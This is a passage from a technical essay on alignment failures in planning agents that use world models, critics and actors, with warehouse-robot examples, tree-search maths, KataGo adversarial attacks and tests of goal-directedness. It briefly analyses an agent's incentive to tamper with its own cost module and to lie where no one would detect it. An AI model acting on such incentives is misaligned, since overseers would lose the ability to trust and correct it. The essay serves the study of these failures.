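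Text-based world models are also less accurate on unusual cases. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that models of computer terminals mispredicted up to 95% of scripts in some difficult categories.

### Targets that cannot be reached

Most planners that generate their own targets pursue some that they cannot reach. Zhao distinguishes permanently unreachable targets from temporarily unreachable ones. In the warehouse, a parcel in a bay with no entrance would be permanently unreachable, while one in a locked bay would be only temporarily unreachable. If $\hat s_T$ is an impossible state, no real cost can follow from it, so $V^*(\hat s_T)$ has no true value and the critic's estimate is arbitrary.

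Training data can contribute to the problem. Hindsight relabelling, a common method, pairs a state with a later state that the agent reached and treats the later one as the target. A network trained only on such pairs gets no examples of unreachable targets. Zhao also used the learned check on targets in agents that plan only during training, where it rejects updates that would destabilise learning.

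This failure comes from a false prediction, though it can look as if the robot is pursuing a strange goal, because it may keep returning to the wall where it predicts an entrance. A correct feasibility estimate would end this behaviour without any change to the explicit cost.

### What the latent state leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the next latent state may omit information that the cost depends on. LeCun favours world models that predict latent states instead of images, an approach he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Imgrund and colleagues say its main advantage is that it can discard unpredictable surface details and concentrate on what matters for planning. But the prediction loss favours information that is easy to predict, which may not be what the cost depends on.

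Suppose a latent state has room for two independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1. LeWorldModel's training pushes its latent states towards this kind of spread to prevent collapse. The encoder can represent any two of three features: the robot's position, with a prediction error of 0.01, the position of a movable shelf, with an error of 0, and the position of a worker's hand, with an error of 0.6. Keeping the robot and the shelf gives a total error of 0.01, while any pair that includes the hand gives at least 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when the encoder omits the hand, which is the hardest feature to predict and probably the most important for safety. Real latent states hold far more features, but a busy warehouse also has more features to represent.

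If two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ differ only in the position of the hand, the encoder $E$ then gives them the same latent state, and for any cost function $c$,

$$E(o_1)=E(o_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad c(E(o_1))=c(E(o_2)).$$

No choice of weights or extra terms can make this cost penalise the robot for hitting the hand. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot's internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop. World models that learn from value or reward can also lose information, but the task determines what they keep.

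The Sensorimotor World Model is trained to predict the next latent state and also to infer which action the agent took from two successive states. This encourages the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions change, which may help explain the model's success on Avoid-T. It does less to preserve information about bystanders, whose movements often have nothing to do with the robot's actions. Engineers could train the encoder to report specific hazards, such as the distance to the nearest person, but only hazards they have thought of.

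The encoder can also add things that are not there. If it was not trained on a particular maze, it may represent the walls of one from its training data, and the planner will then find a route that is good for that maze instead of the actual one.

Byrnes also pointed out, in discussing his critique with readers, that although LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, the latent states it takes as input can change meaning as the encoder keeps learning. Suppose a safety term penalises high values of the fifth number in the latent state because that number represents closeness to people. If further training moves this information to the ninth number, the term will penalise something else, although its code is unchanged. One reader suggested updating the world model slowly enough for the other modules, and people's understanding of the system, to keep up. That would ease the problem but slow learning.

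### Two uses of "inner alignment"

Byrnes uses "inner alignment" for the gap between a plan's score and its true cost. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, he asks whether the value function gives a plan the same value that carrying it out would actually produce. The value function is the counterpart of LeCun's critic.

He warns that this differs from the original use by Hubinger and colleagues, though he thinks the two have much in common. The 2019 usage fits a process like evolution, in which an outer search produces a whole agent whose objective may differ from the one that guided the search. Byrnes has in mind a system whose learning algorithm and reward function people write themselves, while the value function learns from experience. The two usages classify the failures of a planning agent differently:

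| Failure | Inner misalignment in Byrnes's usage? | A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective? |
|---|---|---|
| The critic underestimates the cost of unusual plans | Yes | Only if the critic searches for an objective of its own |
| The world model predicts a future that will not occur | Yes by the wording, though he locates the problem in the critic | No |
| The world model contains a planner with its own goal | Only if this distorts the appeal of plans | Yes |
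| An actor that works alone follows a proxy | Not directly, since it evaluates no plan | Only if the actor searches internally |
| The latent state omits a hazard | No, because the cost omits it too | No |

In the last case, the critic may predict the explicit cost perfectly. This is an outer alignment failure, even if the designers' formula would have been right for a complete state.

Byrnes's usage is more helpful for most of the evidence in this section, because the errors it describes can occur without a hidden search. It also explains why more experience may not be enough to train a good critic. Like the lamp and the label, different value functions can agree throughout training. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for being caught lying produce the same history if the designers have caught every lie so far. The two penalties differ only when the agent considers a lie that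 nobody would detect. The critic is therefore most likely to be wrong about new ideas, which are also what make a capable planner useful.

The critic can also attach a cost to the wrong thing. Byrnes compares this to someone who is punched by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, and is later nervous around Jessa. A critic can only link costs to features that the world model represents, so if the latent state omits the real cause, the critic can attach the cost to another feature instead.

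Perfect inner alignment in this sense could give an agent an incentive to tamper with its own cost module. A critic that forecast the module's future output with complete accuracy would strongly favour a plan that made the module always return low numbers. In LeCun's design, this incentive would come mainly through the critic. Up to the planning horizon, the planner applies the present cost function to the predicted states, so replacing that function does not lower a plan's predicted cost. But the critic learns from the costs in the agent's memory, and it could forecast the low numbers that a replaced module would store there.

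Byrnes concludes that engineers should want updates that bring the critic closer to the designers' intentions, even if other updates would make its forecasts more accurate. He suggests that tools for interpreting neural networks might let engineers compare the critic with those intentions directly. This would bypass the division between inner and outer alignment. He considers that division a good starting point, but he doesn't see inner and outer alignment as two problems with separate solutions.

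### Making the planner cautious

One remedy is to penalise plans whose results are uncertain. Engineers train several world models with different starting weights, called an ensemble, and the planner minimises

$$\bar J(a)+\kappa\,\sigma(a),$$

where $\bar J$ is the average score across the models, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their scores and $\kappa$ a number that sets the level of caution. In the earlier example, suppose one of five models gives a plan that costs 10 a score of 6, while the others score it correctly. The average is 9.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. With $\kappa=1$, the total is 10.8, and the planner prefers the plan that costs 8. But if all five models learned from the same one-sided data, they may all give the score of 6. The penalty is then zero, and the planner makes the same mistake as before.

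Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested whether signals from a single model can reveal its errors. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and calculated three warning signals:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes the image again
- how much the prediction still moves during the last steps of its calculation
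- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with prediction quality, with stronger warnings for worse predictions. This is good evidence that models can often detect unfamiliar situations. However, the sequences came from recordings, not from a planner selecting for low predicted cost. A planner that minimises cost plus a penalty will also favour plans whose penalty is too small, so the signals may be less reliable for the plans it chooses.

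*MEND* (2026) proposes repairing the prediction instead of rejecting the plan. A detector scores each predicted state, and a second component finds the suspicious parts of the scene. The method then moves those parts towards valid states and leaves the rest unchanged. A repaired state might look realistic but still differ from what the action would lead to, so using this method for planning would require evidence that the repairs improve the planner's choices.

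Another type of penalty discourages plans that leave the recorded data. It has to be applied to states and actions together, because the failures in *AnyGoal* occurred even though the states and the actions were each familiar on their own. The measured benefit can be small, as with LePlanner, whose penalty hardly changed the success rate.

### Collecting data where the model is wrong

Hansen and Wang attribute these errors mainly to missing data. They first changed how training sampled the existing recordings, giving equal weight to each task instead of each video frame, which modestly improved predictions on held-out recordings. They then used several methods to collect 50 new episodes for each of ten tasks the model had never seen, and retrained the model on these episodes.

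The table shows prediction quality in decibels, relative to repeating the last image. A negative number means that repeating the image would have been more accurate. Planning scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions without planning scored 0.118.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None, after training with equal task weights | −12.5 | 0.276 |
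| No movement | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to expose likely errors | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these data together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The method that sought out likely errors reached about 90% of the score achieved with expert data, without needing an expert. To collect its data, the agent imagined several action sequences, scored them by the first warning signal, and carried out the highest-scoring one. Random data made the predictions far more accurate but lowered the planning score. Hansen and Wang explain that planning mainly requires accuracy in the narrow range of situations that matter for the task. Each planning score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. All the tasks were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the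 results apply to real robots or much larger models.

A safety penalty keeps the agent away from plans whose outcomes it cannot predict well, while this method of collecting data sends it towards them. Byrnes sees some promise in making an agent want to stay close to its training data, but warns that the obvious ways of doing so would cripple its ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research. A robot with a strong penalty might never try the corridor where its forecast is wrong, and so never correct the forecast.

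Engineers can let the agent explore in a simulator and make it cautious around people. This works only to the extent that the simulator contains the situations the model gets wrong. For situations the simulator lacks, engineers have to either let the real robot carry out plans whose results its model cannot predict well, or accept that it will not learn about those situations.

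## Does the explicit cost decide what the agent does?

A planner can use the explicit cost to judge only the plans it considers. To save time, many agents let a trained actor narrow the options, and some let the actor choose alone. The more an agent relies on its actor, the more a proxy goal in the actor can affect the agent's behavior.

### Three ways to combine a planner and an actor

Suppose the warehouse robot's actor has learned to follow the lamp, and the robot reaches the fork in an episode where the lamp and the label conflict.

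If the robot plans from scratch, the planner draws candidate plans without using the actor and compares their predicted costs. If the predictions are accurate, the robot turns towards the labelled bay. The actor can affect this choice only if its earlier behaviour shaped the data or the critic.

If the actor works alone, the robot turns towards the lit bay. Even if engineers completely rewrote the cost function, the robot would still turn that way until they retrained the actor.

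In seeded search, the actor suggests actions and the planner searches for better ones. A lamp-following actor can bias this search by filling it with routes to the lit bay, and it can also affect how plans are scored. Boyalakuntla and colleagues explain that TD-MPC agents evaluate the last predicted state of a plan using the critic's value for the action the actor would take there. If a three-step plan turns correctly at the fork but ends well before the bay, an accurate critic may still give that last state a low value, because it predicts that the actor would turn back towards the lamp.

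| Arrangement | What a lamp-following actor can do | Effect of editing the explicit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from scratch | Nothing directly | Immediate, up to the planning horizon |
| Search seeded by the actor | Bias which plans the search examines, and sometimes their scores | Depends on the amount of search |
| Actor alone | Choose every action | None before retraining |

### How tree search compromises with the actor

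For agents in the AlphaZero line, we can calculate how strongly the actor influences a seeded search. Each simulation follows one sequence of actions through the model, and at every step it selects the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(a)} .$$

$Q(a)$ is the value the search has found so far for action $a$, where a higher value means a lower cost. $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability the actor gives $a$. $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $n(a)$ is the number that tried $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus for actions that the actor favours and the search has rarely tried.

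DeepMind researchers designed this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a standard optimisation problem. Let $A$ be the number of available actions, and define

$$\hat\pi(a)=\frac{1+n(a)}{A+N},\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt N}{A+N}.$$

Here $\hat\pi(a)$ is the action's share of the simulations, counting one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. With these definitions, the selection rule becomes $Q(a)+\lambda_N P(a)/\hat\pi(a)$.

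Now suppose we could choose the shares $y$ directly, and wanted a high average value without moving far from the actor. We would maximise

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,y).$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $y(a)$ is $Q(a)+\lambda_N P(a)/y(a)$. At $y=\hat\pi$, this is exactly the selection rule. Each simulation therefore goes to the action whose share would raise the objective fastest. At the maximum, the derivative must have the same value $\alpha$ for every action, since otherwise moving some share from one action to another would help. Solving for the shares gives

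$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda_N P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ takes the value that makes the shares add up to 1. If this solution stayed fixed during the search, the real shares would differ from it by at most $(A-1)/(A+N)$, or about two percentage points for two actions and 50 simulations.

Tree search thus maximises value minus a penalty for deviating from the actor's prior. The penalty's weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so a long search depends mostly on the values and a short one mostly on the actor.

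### The robot at the fork

Suppose the labelled bay has a value of 1 and the lit bay 0.5, and the lamp follower gives the labelled bay a prior of 0.01. With two actions and $c=1.25$, the formula gives the shares in the third column below. The last column shows the reverse case, in which the actor correctly gives the labelled bay a prior of 0.99 but the value estimates for the two bays are wrongly swapped.

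| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Labelled bay's share, wrong actor and right values | Labelled bay's share, right actor and wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| 800 | 0.04 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

More search overcomes the actor's proxy if the values are correct. A robot that always takes the action with the larger share would then choose the labelled bay once it runs about 20 simulations. But if the values are wrong, more search overrides even a good actor, so the robot might deliver the parcel correctly after 5 simulations and go to the wrong bay after 50.

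These figures are too optimistic for short searches, because the formula assumes that both values are available from the start. The search has to try the labelled bay before it can use that bay's value of 1. In the implementation that Grill and colleagues describe, an untried action starts with the lowest value found anywhere in the search so far. If the lit bay has returned 0.5 every time, the labelled bay also starts at 0.5, and its bonus is not large enough for it to be selected until after 98 simulations. A search of 5 or 50 simulations would therefore never try the labelled bay. A search of 800 would try the lit bay for about the first hundred simulations and the labelled bay for nearly all the rest, giving the labelled bay a share of about 88%.

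A prior of 0.001 would delay the first try until after 998 simulations, beyond the budget of 800. If the prior is exactly zero, the exploration bonus stays at zero however long the search runs, so the search never corrects the actor. The optimisation problem does not describe the search in this case. It would still assign the labelled bay 20%, 66% and 91%, because its penalty discourages neglecting actions that the actor favours but not choosing actions that the actor rules out. The proofs avoid this discrepancy by assuming that every prior is positive. Networks usually output small positive probabilities, not exact zeros, but a small enough probability has the same effect within any practical budget.

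Grill and colleagues recommend using the exact solution instead of the visit shares when the agent searches, acts and learns. On the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, this clearly improved MuZero's scores with 5 simulations per move, but the two versions performed about equally well with roughly 24 or more. Using the exact solution would let the robot respond as soon as the search discovered a high value, but the search would still have to try the labelled bay to discover it. Planners that draw only some of their candidates from the actor, such as BMPC's, are more likely to do so.

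### What search added in MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much MuZero gains from search on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and Go on a small board. It scales the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
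|---|---|
| None (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the actor should learn | 68.5% |
| For both purposes in training, with the actor alone in the test | 90.3% |
| In training and in the test | 100% |

Search therefore helped the agent mostly through training. Searching during the test helped only slightly on most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm. An agent can keep 90.3% of its score when it acts without comparing any plans, so good performance on familiar tasks is very weak evidence that it uses the objective when choosing actions.

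Extra search didn't reliably help either. Training used 10 to 50 simulations per move on the seven tasks in this comparison. With 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the model with the true simulator improved the median by about two points, though the score on *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled.

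Breadth-first search ignores the actor's prior and expands every action in turn. Performance collapsed under this search, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, but this did much worse than following the actor. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors in the value estimates, which are more likely for actions that the actor rarely takes.

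Planning from scratch would therefore remove the lamp follower's influence, but it would require a critic that is accurate over a much wider range of actions. The actor's prior keeps the search away from actions whose values nobody has checked, as well as from the labelled bay.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified *Pac-Man* and tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the true simulator helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. The experiment measured skill in unfamiliar mazes and did not test for proxy goals, but it gives little reason to expect that search will generally correct an actor's mistakes outside its training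 situations.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The rules of Go define the objective exactly, and an AlphaZero-style program searches with those rules, so neither a misspecified objective nor an inaccurate world model can explain its failures. Only its learned estimates of moves and positions can be wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

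The table includes later tests from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), in which new attackers played against better defended versions.

| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024 network, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
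| Network after nine rounds of training against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The results for one million and ten million simulations come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but will not by itself produce a fully robust agent.

By the formula for $\lambda_N$, with the robot's constant of 1.25, ten million simulations would reduce the weight on the prior to about 0.0004. The actor's prior could then hardly influence the choice at the current position, though it would still guide the search at positions deep in the tree, which receive few visits. KataGo's misplaced confidence suggests that the value estimates are the main problem. This resembles the last column of the robot's table, except that KataGo's estimates improve somewhat with longer search.

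Training on the weakness fixed it only narrowly. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, later raising this to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues adapted the attack and beat them too. Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo with 18% of its games played against the latest attacker. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play alone gives the program too little variety.

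In the grid-world experiments on goal misgeneralization, training with a large enough share of conflicting levels often taught the agent the intended goal. The Go results suggest that a share that works for one form of a conflict may not work for another, even when the two forms look almost identical to a person.

KataGo is trying to win here but misjudges its position, so it is not pursuing a proxy goal. Its attackers could query its network without limit, and no one exploited the weakness in years of ordinary play, so these win rates can't be used to estimate how often a planning agent would fail by accident. They do show that an agent with a correct objective, an exact model and a very long search can still fail because of an error in a trained estimate.

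### Different planners with the same score

The two recent learned planners, LePlanner and RP1, let us compare search with a trained network on the same world model. Sommer and Schilling varied both the planner and the score. On 25-step TwoRoom tasks with LeWorldModel, three hand-designed planners succeeded in 71% to 95% of trials when they minimised latent distance, and in 95% to 100% when they minimised the critic's estimate. The choice of score mattered more than the search method on these short tasks. On 100-step tasks, the three planners reached 68% to 73% with the critic, while RP1 reached 99%, so a better planner can make a large difference when the score is the same.

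The two networks also differ in how easily they could learn a proxy. RP1's network doesn't receive the scene or the goal, so a lamp could influence it only by changing the plan's score or gradient. The controller that Bansal and colleagues trained receives camera frames, so if a bright patch always marked the goal in training, it could in principle learn to propose plans that lead towards the patch.

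### Changing the cost without retraining

Ordinary performance doesn't show whether an agent consults its cost or has memorised good behaviour. Psychologists had the same problem with animals and developed a test called outcome devaluation.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food by making them ill after they ate it away from the lever. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than the others did. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing despite the aversion. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed when it changes with the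 food's value and habitual when it doesn't.

An agent with a cost module is easier to test, because engineers can change the value of an outcome by editing a number. Suppose the label names bay A, and the actor has correctly learned to give bay A a prior of 0.99. Engineers then raise the cost of delivering there, so that the value of bay A falls from 1 to 0 while bay B stays at 0.5. A simple measure of the response is

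$$D=\frac{p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the share of episodes in which the robot goes to bay A. If the robot samples its action from the shares in Grill and colleagues' formula, $D$ is 23% with 5 simulations, 66% with 50 and 91% with 800. As before, this assumes that the search already knows both values. An actor that works alone and does not receive the cost as an input must have a $D$ of zero.

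A full test could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze all the weights. Record the robot's choices when it plans from scratch, when it uses seeded search with several budgets, and when the actor works alone.
2. Raise the cost of bay A until bay B is the better destination, and repeat the episodes with the same starting positions and random seeds. Allow no learning.
3. Run some episodes in which the robot can reach the bay within the planning horizon, and others in which it can't.
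4. Resume training and count the updates until the actor's choices match the new cost.

The third step is necessary because editing the cost module does not update the critic, which learned from the old costs. If the delivery lies beyond the planning horizon, even a planner that ignores the actor may continue towards bay A. The fourth step measures how long a habit persists after the cost that produced it has changed.

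A robot might also fail to switch because it is unable to. Engineers should therefore check that it delivers reliably to bay B when the label names bay B and the cost is unchanged. They should also run a sham version that adds the same amount to the cost of both bays. This leaves the best plan unchanged, so any difference in behaviour would indicate that the edit has disrupted the robot. In another version, they should lower the cost of bay B instead of raising that of bay A. If the robot switches to bay B whichever cost is changed, it has shown that it can follow the new cost. Merely stopping or wandering when the cost of bay A rises is not enough.

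| Result after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Planning from scratch switches, seeded search does not | The actor's suggestions keep bay B out of the search |
| Both switch when the bay is within the horizon, but not when it is beyond | The critic still forecasts the old costs |
| Neither switches, and the predicted costs rank the bays wrongly even within the horizon | The world model or the latent state is at fault |
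| Behaviour also changes in the sham version | The edit disrupted the agent |

If a simulator is available, comparing predicted costs with true costs would help confirm these explanations. The *AnyGoal* experiments already come close to the first arrangement, since they gave new goals to a planner that had no actor, without retraining the world model.

Learned planners such as RP1 are an intermediate case. RP1 takes the score directly as an input, so it should respond to an edited score to some extent. But Sommer and Schilling train a new planner for each world model because the scale and structure of the scores and gradients change, and a large edit might cause the same problem.

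The test shows whether the present cost influences behaviour, but not what an unresponsive actor is pursuing. A label reader and a lamp follower that act alone will both ignore the edit, and if the lamp also lights bay A, they will make the same choice. To tell them apart, engineers need episodes in which the lamp and the label conflict. A good response to one edit is also weak evidence of how the agent will respond to others, such as a new penalty for something that the latent state omits.

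### Measuring which goal fits

Once engineers have records of an agent's behaviour, they can ask how well a particular goal predicts it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a quantity for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For one decision $d$ among $k$ options in a situation $s$, and a candidate utility function $U$, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d|s)-\log\tfrac1k\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d|s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U|d,s]} .$$

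The model policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with a level of competence set by $\beta$, and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better this policy predicts the agent's behaviour than a random guess does. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese has the maximum for two options, $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and one that moves at random has 0. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change MEG, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. MEG is also zero for any utility that the agent's decisions cannot affect.

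Applying this to the warehouse shows how much the result depends on the choice of episodes.

| Share of conflicting episodes | Label reader, scored for the labelled bay | Lamp follower, scored for the labelled bay | Lamp follower, scored for the lit bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On episodes like those in training, the intended goal explains the lamp follower almost as well as the proxy does. At 50% conflicts, the difference is as large as it can be. At 100%, the lamp follower gets the full score for the goal it always fails to achieve, because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and always missing the labelled bay is as systematic as always reaching it. The paper notes this property and suggests multiplying the score by −1 whenever the agent does worse than random choice, which would give −0.69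 here.

When nobody knows which goal to test, MEG can take the best score over a class of utility functions. The class needs limits, because if it includes functions that reward whatever the agent did in each situation, any consistent behaviour will get a perfect score. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, since the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start instead from the idea that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions. They generate sets of policies that are increasingly goal-directed, beginning with policies drawn at random, and look for features of reward maximisation that rarely occur by chance. This could help identify a policy that seems to be maximising something, even if its goal is unknown.

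Neither approach distinguishes a cached policy from one that uses the cost to choose actions. A lookup table that listed the correct turn for every label would get the same 0.69 as a planner that computed each route from the explicit cost. The two would behave differently only if someone changed the cost.
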